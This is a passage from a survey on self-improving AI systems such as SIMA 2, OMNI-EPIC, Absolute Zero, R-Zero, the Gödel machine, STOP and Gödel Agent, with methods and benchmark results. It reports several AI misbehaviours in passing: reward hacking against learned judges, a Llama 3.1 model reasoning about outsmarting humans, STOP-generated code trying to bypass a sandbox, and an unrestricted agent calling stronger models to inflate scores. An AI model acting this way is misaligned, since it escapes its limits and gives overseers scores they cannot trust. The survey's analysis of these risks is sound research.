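*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a later game-playing agent from Google DeepMind that also practises on tasks that people did not set. Unlike Voyager, it sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse like a human player, and it learns by changing its weights instead of storing programs.

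SIMA 2 is a small version of Google's Gemini model that the researchers trained mostly on recordings of people playing games. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly came from people. Without this training, the same Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games.

To let the agent improve itself, the researchers added two more copies of Gemini. The task setter proposes something the agent could probably do next, based on the current state of the game. The reward model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The researchers adjusted its scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. Training on the scored attempts then changes the agent's weights. The task setter can also use the results to choose tasks that practise the agent's weaker skills.

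The SIMA Team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024 that they had kept out of the agent's training. They first used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At the start the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them, and by the end it scored above 50 on every one. Its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. However, the same reward model had guided the training and scored these results, so the test could not rule out reward hacking, in which an agent learns behaviour that earns high scores without completing the task.

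In a second experiment, the researchers trained the agent using the task setter, then gave it instructions by hand and measured how far it got through ASKA's own technology tree. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Progress in the game does not depend on the reward model's scores, so this is better evidence that the agent had learned something useful.

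The researchers also trained the agent in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates 3D worlds from text or images. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. The tasks mainly involved navigation, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

Updating a model's weights can affect abilities unrelated to the game. SIMA 2's initial training on games and human-suggested tasks had already lowered its score by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, relative to the original Gemini model. Adding a program to Voyager's library leaves GPT-4's other abilities unchanged, but SIMA 2 can learn movements that would be hard to write as a program. In both systems, researchers still designed the procedure for setting tasks, scoring them and training the agent.

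### Whether self-written skills help

Skill libraries have since spread beyond games. A skill for a current agent is usually a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or examples. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million such skills in public collections. They also tested how much skills help on 87 automatically checked tasks, ranging from office work to cybersecurity. Skills written or selected by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software.

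Li and colleagues found that agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its developer's own agent software. Each agent wrote skills for a task and then tried to solve it using only those skills. Success rates fell by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 percentage points compared with having no skills, while expert skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Records of the attempts showed several causes: some agents never opened their skills, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but stated confidently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a much smaller loss of 1.3 points from an earlier edition of the benchmark, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

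These results do not contradict Voyager's, because the agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, whereas Voyager keeps a program only after it has run in the game and passed a check. *OpenSkill* (2026) supports the idea that this difference matters. Its experiments included agents that planned their skills, wrote them and reread them for gaps without outside feedback. They succeeded on 30.7% of tasks, about the same as agents without skills. Voyager's critic is also a language model, but unlike an agent rereading its own notes, it has information about what happened in the game.

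Self-written skills can still help in some settings. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that they improved results on SkillLearnBench, a benchmark of tasks that depend on skills, although skills written by people helped more. *SkillGenBench* (2026) separates writing a skill for a known task from building a library before the tasks are known. It finds large differences between methods and reports that reusable skills are especially hard to produce. Voyager's curriculum avoids part of this difficulty by choosing tasks close to what the agent can already do, so a skill written for one task has a good chance of helping with the next.

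## OMNI-EPIC and Absolute Zero: language models that write the tasks

Voyager relied on GPT-4 to decide which Minecraft tasks were interesting. Any system that invents its own tasks needs a way to make this judgement, because a task can be new and learnable but still pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Every arrangement is new and the agent improves at each one, but it never learns anything else. A difficulty test such as POET's minimal criterion would not help, because each arrangement may be neither too easy nor too hard.

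Earlier researchers tried to define interestingness with a formula, but their algorithms often scored well without producing anything interesting. Zhang and colleagues instead use a language model to predict what people would find interesting, and they call it a model of interestingness.

### Learning progress and interest in OMNI

OMNI first estimates which tasks the agent is currently learning. It keeps a running average of the agent's success rate on each task, p_recent, and smooths it again to get a slower average, p_gradual. The learning progress is

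LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|.

The function f enlarges differences between low success rates, so a rise from 5% to 15% counts for more than a rise from 85% to 95%. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also picks out tasks that the agent is forgetting.

The language model then receives a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to judge as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so if two tasks have the same learning progress and only one is boring, the agent practises the interesting one 1,000 times as often.

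Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also tested it in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as going to a ball and then opening a door. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

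| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI, of 1,364 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. Collecting five pieces of wood probably takes little more skill than collecting one.

The results hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with an oracle, an ideal judge of interest they built for comparison. But they had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and most people could spot a task that differs from another only by a number. Recognising which unfamiliar task will be useful later is much harder.

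In a simulated kitchen, OMNI used GPT-4 to invent the tasks as well. For each task, GPT-4 also wrote code listing the states that the kitchen had to pass through. To pick up an apple and put it down, for example, the agent first had to be holding the apple and then not holding it. OMNI's agent learned more tasks than agents given randomly generated ones, but the comparison was weak because the random tasks could have up to ten stages and most were too hard.

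### How OMNI-EPIC writes an environment

In the kitchen GPT-4 could set new goals but could not change the world. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let a language model write the world too. They wanted to move towards what Clune calls Darwin completeness, the ability to generate any possible learning environment. OMNI-EPIC starts with an archive of three task descriptions written by the researchers and repeats the following steps:

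1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones that the agent failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and proposes a new task in words.
3. A language model writes Python code for the environment. The code sets up the world, updates it at each time step, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt ends. The model also writes a separate function that checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
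4. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. If the task is not interesting, OMNI-EPIC discards it.
5. Reinforcement learning trains an agent in the new environment, starting from a copy of the agent that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. The success check runs. If the agent has succeeded, the task joins the archive. If not, the language model changes the reward or simplifies the world, and training starts again. After a set number of attempts OMNI-EPIC stores the task as a failure.

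The system considers how interesting a task is in step 2 and again in step 4 because the language models of the time could not process the whole archive at once. A proposal might therefore repeat a task the model had not seen. Faldor and colleagues also argue that models are often better at evaluating an idea than at producing a good one.

The reward and the success check have different purposes. For a task of running forward, the reward might depend on speed and on cyclic joint movements, which helps the agent learn a natural gait. The success check only tests whether the agent has passed a certain point. Training never uses this check, so the agent has less opportunity to exploit its flaws. But the same language model writes both functions, so both may be wrong in the same way if it misinterprets the task.

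Because OMNI-EPIC has no numerical test of difficulty, the language model has to use the agent's record of successes and failures to infer what it can learn. In one run, after agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC proposed a bridge with both. The agent that had crossed the moving segments learned to cross the new bridge after further training. Another agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the pushing.

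### What OMNI-EPIC produced

Faldor and colleagues used an existing physics simulator and a robot modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*, which could move forward and backward, turn, jump or do nothing. To see what OMNI-EPIC would propose over a long run, they skipped the training and assumed that the robot solved every task. Over 200 iterations, OMNI-EPIC proposed tasks with buttons, levers, moving platforms and balls to kick past obstacles, although none of the three starting tasks had contained moving objects. The run shows how varied the proposals were, but not whether a robot could learn the tasks.

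The researchers also ran the full system five times with training. In the run they describe in most detail, agents solved 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the interest check rejected one. Fifty people judged whether agents had succeeded, and their judgements agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time. The disagreements matter because a task wrongly marked as solved can become the starting point for harder ones.

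Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, tested the archive and the judgement of interest. OMNI-EPIC produced significantly more varied tasks than either reduced version. But each version was run only three times, so the exact form of the paper's statistical test could not have given a p-value below 0.05, even if every run of one version had beaten every run of the other.

The second comparison used five runs with training and an extended form of ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new environments created and solved. The extended form counted a task only if a language model also rated it interesting. The full system again did best, and its count kept rising for as long as the researchers had the resources to run it. This measure favours OMNI-EPIC over the version without a model of interestingness, because OMNI-EPIC also uses a language model's ratings of interest to select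 its tasks.

The simulator still limits what OMNI-EPIC can create. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting it modify simulators or write new ones, which would in principle let it create any environment a computer can simulate. They searched online for copies of its environments and found none, but could not rule out that it was reproducing something from its training data.

### Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves the tasks

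OMNI-EPIC trains robots, while the language model that writes their tasks stays frozen. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model both to propose tasks and to solve them. It builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. People usually supply the questions and answers, but here the model invents the questions and a Python interpreter works out the answers. A training algorithm that the researchers wrote updates the model's weights, so the model does not edit them directly.

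Each task involves a program p, an input i and the output o that the program gives for that input. Suppose the model proposes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, with the input [3, 4, 6]. Python runs it and gets 10. Absolute Zero can turn this into three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 10.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. The list [10] is as good as the original, because Python only checks that the program returns 10.
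- In induction, it sees a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. Python tests the result on further examples that the model has not seen.

Before accepting a task, Absolute Zero checks that the program runs without errors, uses no forbidden modules and gives the same output when run twice. The proposer's prompt contains six earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. The starting collection grew from one program that returns its input.

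To reward the proposer, Absolute Zero lets the model attempt each new task several times and calculates the average success rate, r̄:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

In the experiments, the model attempted each task eight times. If it succeeded twice, r̄ would be 2/8 = 0.25 and the proposer's reward would be 0.75. With six successes the reward would be 0.25, and with eight or none it would be zero.

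Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, to a task the model solves only once in eight attempts. With so few attempts, the reward also depends on luck. If the model can solve a task 10% of the time, it would still fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time, and the proposer would get no reward.

The Python interpreter is a strict check on answers because a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot change what a program returns. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with learned reward models, which a system can exploit more easily. But running a program cannot show whether the task was worthwhile. A long calculation with arbitrary numbers could earn the proposer a high reward simply because the solver often makes mistakes on it, and Absolute Zero has no model of interestingness to reject such tasks.

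### Results without curated questions

Zhao and colleagues trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares two of the trained models with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on 57,000 curated questions in mathematics and science. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
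|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Open-Reasoner-Zero's training | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder with Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best 7B model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the strongest earlier model in their comparison, by 1.8 points. But their model started from a version of Qwen specialised in coding, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. That is still remarkably close for a method that used no curated questions, although Qwen had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

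The improvement in mathematics is the more surprising result, because every training task was about code. Starting from the coding model, Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Two versions of AceCoder, which started from the same model and trained on 22,000 curated coding tasks, gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

In these experiments, training the proposer mattered less than having varied tasks with reliable answers. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the general model scored 45.4 overall instead of 46.8, keeping 5.6 of the 7 points gained by the full method. Removing the earlier examples from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8, and training on deduction alone lowered it to 43.3.

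Zhao and colleagues also reported worrying text from a version of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, during training. In one chain of reasoning, the model described the aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and said they had seen several instances of concerning reasoning from this model. A few passages are not evidence that the model was pursuing such an aim, and the researchers did not test whether the text affected its behaviour. But the reward depended on the answer and its format, so it did not discourage such reasoning. They acknowledge that they did not address how to manage such a system safely, and conclude that it still needs human oversight.

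### R-Zero and Agent0: answers by majority vote

For many questions, no program can check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Training alternates between the two, with one frozen while the other learns (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). The Solver answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. It does not use the Challenger's own answer (*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, 2026).

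If p is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, the main part of the Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The reward is highest when half the answers agree. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) also describes a penalty for questions worded too much like others in the same batch.

Suppose the Solver answers 12 in five of eight attempts and 15 in the other three. Then p is 0.625 and the Challenger earns 0.75. R-Zero trains the Solver to answer 12 even if the right answer is 15. Absolute Zero would not make this mistake on a coding task, because Python calculates the answer.

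R-Zero nevertheless improved the scores of the models Huang and colleagues tested. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests after three rounds. A majority vote can therefore provide a useful training signal when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

*Agent0* (2025) extends this approach to agents that use tools as they reason. According to Stash's *Trend 1 — Self-play, but only with an Anchor*, a summary of workshop papers, it also uses two copies of one model and favours questions on which about half the answers agree. It adds a penalty for repetition and a reward for tool use. The tool reward addresses a weakness that *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* identifies in R-Zero's formula, which measures how uncertain the solver is but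 not whether a tool would help. Tools can make calculations more reliable, though they don't fix badly posed questions. Stash reports improvements of 18% in mathematics and 24% in general reasoning over the original model.

### Who supplies the standard

Each system needs a standard for choosing tasks and another for recognising success, and the two can come from different places.

| System | What makes a task worth setting | What counts as success |
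|---|---|---|
| OMNI | Learning progress and a language model's judgement | The game's own rewards, or checks written by GPT-4 in the kitchen |
| OMNI-EPIC | A language model's judgement, using past successes and failures | Code written by a language model |
| Absolute Zero | The solver succeeds sometimes but not always | The result of running a program |
| R-Zero | The solver's answers disagree | The solver's most common answer |

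This dependence on an outside standard is much older than language models. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. A model of interestingness automates part of that work, but its standard still comes from what people have written. It might reject a strange task that would have become a valuable stepping stone. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive will help the model judge discoveries unlike anything in its training data, but they leave this for future research.

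Later systems use other ways to judge success. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models play zero-sum games, whose rules determine the winner. The paper reports that the reasoning learned this way transfers beyond the games. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a third model to score answers, which suits questions whose answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. However, a trained judge is vulnerable to reward hacking.

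### Whether the gains continue

Absolute Zero's results suggest that larger models can keep learning from their own tasks for longer. On tests similar to the training tasks, the 3B coding model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the 7B and 14B models continued to improve. Overall scores on the coding and mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.7 points for the 3B model, 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B. But training lasted only 500 steps, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether the models could keep improving indefinitely.

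In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that many such systems soon plateau. They conclude from experiments on a coding task that a system can keep generating new training data that gives it nothing more to learn in the next round. In their view, improvement lasts only if the amount of learnable information rises from one round to the next.

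*R-Diverse* identifies two ways this can happen in self-play. First, a system may enforce variety only within each batch, so the question writer can return to old types of question in later rounds. Second, questions may look different but require almost the same reasoning, as in OMNI's silverware problem. For example, a question about two trains and another about two pipes filling a tank may need identical algebra. R-Zero's repetition penalty is open to both problems because it compares the wording of questions within a single batch.

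*R-Diverse* responds by keeping a memory of questions from earlier rounds and measuring variety by the skills that questions require. Across ten benchmarks, its gains lasted for more rounds than those of earlier methods. *Beyond Uncertainty* instead changes the reward, adding a term for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

Some systems get worse instead of levelling off. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues note that self-play training has often become unstable or collapsed, and that researchers have usually tried to fix this by redesigning the reward. They argue that stability also depends on which of the proposer's tasks enter the training pool. Absolute Zero controls both the reward and the pool, since Python rejects broken tasks before training and checks the answers afterwards. R-Zero has no comparable outside check on its answers, so the Solver can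 learn its own consistent mistakes in the next round.

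## The Gödel machine and the Self-Taught Optimizer: from proving an improvement to testing it

People wrote the improvement procedure for every system described so far, and that procedure doesn't change as the system improves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a theoretical program that could rewrite all its own software, including the part that looks for improvements. It would make a change only after proving mathematically that the change was worthwhile. Twenty years later, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) used a language model to rewrite the code of an improvement program and chose among the new versions by testing them.

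### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine runs in discrete time steps until the end of its lifetime, T. Its software starts with two parts. An ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, receives inputs and chooses actions. A proof searcher looks for changes that are provably useful.

A utility function defines what counts as useful. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from now on:

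u(s, Env) = E[Σ r(τ) | s, Env], summed over τ from the present step to T.

Here s is the state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, and r(τ) is the reward at step τ. Time spent searching for proofs counts as lost reward, because the machine could have used that time to earn it.

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs a formal description of itself and its surroundings. Its programmers supply this as axioms, which cover:

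- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- what computation costs and which inputs count as reward
- what they know about the environment, which may only be a set of possible probability distributions
- the initial software, including the proof searcher
- the utility function
- the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability.

Including the software in its own description isn't circular. Some ordinary programs can print their own source code, and the machine relies on the same principle. It then works as follows:

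1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each can add an axiom, derive a theorem from earlier ones, or record part of the machine's memory as an observed fact. No instruction lets it add a step that breaks the rules of logic.
2. The small program also writes a candidate rewrite, which may replace any of the software.
3. The machine checks whether the latest theorem is a target theorem. This has the form: u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(keep searching at time t₁).
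4. If it is, and there is still time before t₁, the machine runs the candidate. Otherwise the search continues.

A rewrite could even replace the utility function, but the machine must first prove that the change is beneficial under the current one. It therefore cannot adopt a new utility function just because that function would assign larger rewards.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one, so the machine does not greedily take the first small improvement and miss a larger one. The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. The proof is short because the option to keep searching already includes everything the searcher would find later.

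Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one unit of reward per step. A candidate rewrite would double the reward but delete the proof searcher, giving a total of 2,000. If the searcher would otherwise, after 200 steps, find a program that earns five units per step, continuing is worth 200 × 1 + 800 × 5 = 4,200, so the target theorem is false and the machine should not switch. A rewrite that doubled the reward and left the searcher running as before would be worth 200 × 2 + 800 × 5 = 4,400, so the machine could switch at once if it found the proof.

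The same reasoning covers all later rewrites. A change that raised the reward now but made the machine worse at improving itself would pass only if the gain outweighed the loss. For example, if all reward comes from pressing a lever as fast as possible, the best rewrite may delete the proof searcher.

"Globally optimal" here means only that making a rewrite now is better than waiting for this particular searcher to find another, not that the rewrite is better than every possible program. The theorem also depends on the axioms being true as well as consistent. If they give a robot's battery life as ten hours when it is really two, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests proving statements about probabilities instead of certainties.

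### Why the design is impractical

The main obstacle is the time it takes to find proofs. The initial searcher assigns each proof-writing program w a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer programs. In phase i, it runs every program with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. If w needs f steps to produce a proof, the whole search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps.

With ten possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, P(w) is 10⁻²⁰. Even if that program needed only 1,000 steps, the search could take 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. In theory the search is still efficient, because the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could also rewrite its searcher to be faster, but the slow searcher would first have to find a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber suggests supplying useful theorems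 as extra axioms, but leaves open which ones to choose.

Incompleteness is a separate limit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would therefore have to ignore any improvement whose benefit did not follow from its axioms. Environments can even be constructed in which the machine can never prove a target theorem, and so never changes.

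In practice, the difficulty of finding proofs matters more. Many useful changes have simple proofs in principle, because the machine only has to prove which option is better, not how much each is worth. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the short time it takes to install the change. But for an agent built on a language model, even simple claims about future performance would require proofs about how a network with billions of weights responds to new inputs.

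Engineers regularly adopt changes that they cannot prove useful, because they can test them. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that the limits of proof should not worry anyone because people can't do much about an improvement that has no proof either. His own earlier success-story algorithm also relied on testing. It let a learning program modify itself, checked from time to time whether reward was coming in faster, and undid changes that had not led to a lasting increase. Ren and colleagues mention a 2012 effort to implement a Gödel machine, but the language-model systems that followed rely on tests.

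### STOP: an improver that works on its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with an improver, a program that improves other programs. It takes a utility function u, an existing solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L).

The first version, called the seed improver, is a few lines long. It gives the language model the current solution and a description of the utility function, prompts it for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. Given a slow sorting program and a utility function that measures speed, it would return the fastest version the model produced.

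An improver is also a program, so it can take its own code as the solution to improve. This requires a utility function for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. For a set D of tasks, each with its own utility function and starting solution, the meta-utility is

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

In other words, STOP runs the improver on every task, scores the resulting programs and takes the average. Each new improver comes from applying the previous one to itself:

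Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

In the first round, the seed improver sends its own code to the language model and receives several candidate improvers. Each candidate then tries to improve the task programs, and the one with the best results becomes the improver for the second round. The tasks and the meta-utility stay fixed. The model's weights also stay fixed, which is why Zelikman and colleagues say that this is not full recursive self-improvement.

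The meta-utility measures how well an improver works on tasks, and only indirectly how well it would improve another improver. Zelikman and colleagues assume the two abilities are correlated. They also sketch a more direct measure, in which a weighted coin flip determines at each stage whether the program works on a task or first produces a new version of itself. A program's score then depends partly on how well its successors perform. Their experiments used the simpler meta-utility.

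### Results with GPT-4 and weaker models

The main task was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some of the positions in a string of ten bits and labels the string by whether those positions contain an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong. A program sees labelled examples and has to predict the labels of new strings within a short time limit. Guessing gets about half of them right.

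With GPT-4, the seed improver produced programs that scored about 61%. Over five runs, the average score on new problems rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, although scores in individual runs sometimes fell between rounds. A fixed improver that kept prompting for changes to its best solution until its budget ran out scored 64.2% without any self-improvement.

Weaker models made their improvers worse on average. GPT-3.5 started at 65%, ahead of GPT-4, whose more complicated programs timed out more often. But only 3 of GPT-3.5's 25 runs gained at least three percentage points. One of its ideas was to replace text at random in a few lines of code, which did little damage to a short task program but much more to the improver's longer code. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, declined more slowly, partly because it mostly made harmless changes such as rewording prompts. The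 procedure was the same for all three models, so STOP works only if the model can write a better improver than the one it receives.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, produced with GPT-4 after four rounds on the parity task, and tested it on five new tasks without further changes.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
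| Comparing strings on a grid | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical conditions (3SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the new improver did better than the old one on all five tasks when both received the same starting programs. It suggests that STOP found a generally better way to search for programs, although the table covers only one selected improver. None of the tasks involved improving another improver, so the result is not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

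Zelikman and colleagues also found that a small share of the code the models generated tried to bypass a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs safely.

### Search strategies that GPT-4 rediscovered

Most of the improvers that GPT-4 wrote put a known search method around calls to a language model:

- Beam search, the most common, keeps the few best solutions and tries to improve each of them.
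- Genetic algorithms combine and alter solutions from a population. Many of GPT-4's versions changed random characters, which almost always breaks a program, but some more sensibly asked the language model to make the changes.
- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, and does so less often as the search goes on. This can help it escape a local optimum.
- Bandit methods divide the remaining attempts between solutions that have done well and ones the search has rarely tried.
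- Some improvers split a program into its functions and worked on one at a time.

One improver from the tenth round kept its three best solutions and switched between refining them and asking the model for more varied ideas. It adjusted the balance according to which approach had recently produced more improvements.

These methods are decades old, so GPT-4's training data probably described them. Using them to organise calls to a language model was newer. Tree of Thoughts, a method similar to beam search, appeared after the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended in 2021. STOP did not select every strategy that GPT-4 proposed, so the list is better evidence of the range of strategies GPT-4 could propose than of how well each one works.

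### What a finite test cannot guarantee

Replacing the proof with a test makes self-modification practical and lets a system adopt changes that nobody could prove useful. But a good score on some inputs does not guarantee how a program will behave on others. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example that resembles the parity task, in which a hidden rule is applied to the last three binary digits of a number. Suppose the correct rule outputs 1 when exactly one of the last two digits is 1, while a candidate program outputs the third digit from the end.

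| Input | Last three digits | Correct rule | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The candidate passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. The test on 6 added no information, because for every rule of this kind the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6. Testing 3, 5 and 1 would have identified the rule. A few tests can therefore be as good as a proof if the possible rules are known in advance, but Lu proves that no general method can find such a set of tests for arbitrary programs.

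Without that knowledge, testing can still give a statistical guarantee. Zelikman and colleagues prove that if n tasks are drawn independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ every improver of up to l characters has a test score within ε of its true average, where

ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ))/n)

and |Σ| is the number of different characters available. For improvers of up to 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, guaranteeing a margin of five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 3.7 million tasks. The main experiment used five copies of one task, each scored on 20 parity problems.

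The number is so large because a search can choose among enormously many programs, some of which will score well by luck. For a single improver chosen before the test, about 740 new tasks would give the same guarantee. A held-out test, on tasks that played no part in the search, is therefore much more informative than the score that guided the search. These are worst-case figures, and real errors may be much smaller. But even a perfect estimate applies only to tasks from the same source. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) likewise notes that benchmark gains do not show that a self-modifying agent is safe or better at other kinds of task.

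A target theorem also accounts for every later rewrite, whereas STOP's test compares candidates only by how well they improve the task programs now. STOP may therefore reject a useful stepping stone, especially because it passes only one improver to the next round and keeps no archive.

Neither method protects against a badly chosen goal. An early version of the parity test had a flaw in how it compared lists of answers, which gave some programs an accuracy of over 1,000%. A Gödel machine with the same flaw in its utility function could have proved that exploiting the flaw was the best thing to do.

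### Gödel Agent: editing code while it runs

In STOP, a loop outside the improver's control runs each improver to the end before replacing it. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes this separation. Its agent can read and change its own code in the computer's memory while running, a technique called monkey patching.

Yin and colleagues write π for the agent's way of solving tasks, I for its way of improving, r for its latest score and g for its goal. In a system with a fixed improvement procedure, only π changes:

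πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ).

In Gödel Agent, both can change:

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g).

The agent starts with four basic actions. It can read its own code, test its current solver, rewrite either the solver or the improvement code, and call its improvement function again. Each call uses the latest version of the code, so an edit to the improvement code takes effect in the next step. Unlike the Gödel machine, the agent edits its code without first proving that the edit will help, then checks whether its score has gone up.

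GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, proposed the changes, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran the resulting solvers. Yin and colleagues started with a simple prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and allowed up to 30 rounds of changes. They scored the changes on small sets of questions and the final solvers on separate sets. The table also includes Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed program designs new agents.

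| Test | Step-by-step prompt | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Gödel Agent was clearly better than Meta Agent Search only in mathematics, as the margins of error overlap on the other three tests. A full run across the four tests cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. A version without restrictions reached 90.6% in mathematics, but mainly because it started sending questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o, which raises the score without improving the agent's own methods.

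The agent made a more substantial change in the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompts, it replaced the language model with an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle. In other runs it also edited its improvement code, for example by adding more detailed error reports. Yin and colleagues describe this as recursive self-improvement, but the scores do not show how much of the gain came from better improvement code and how much from having more attempts.

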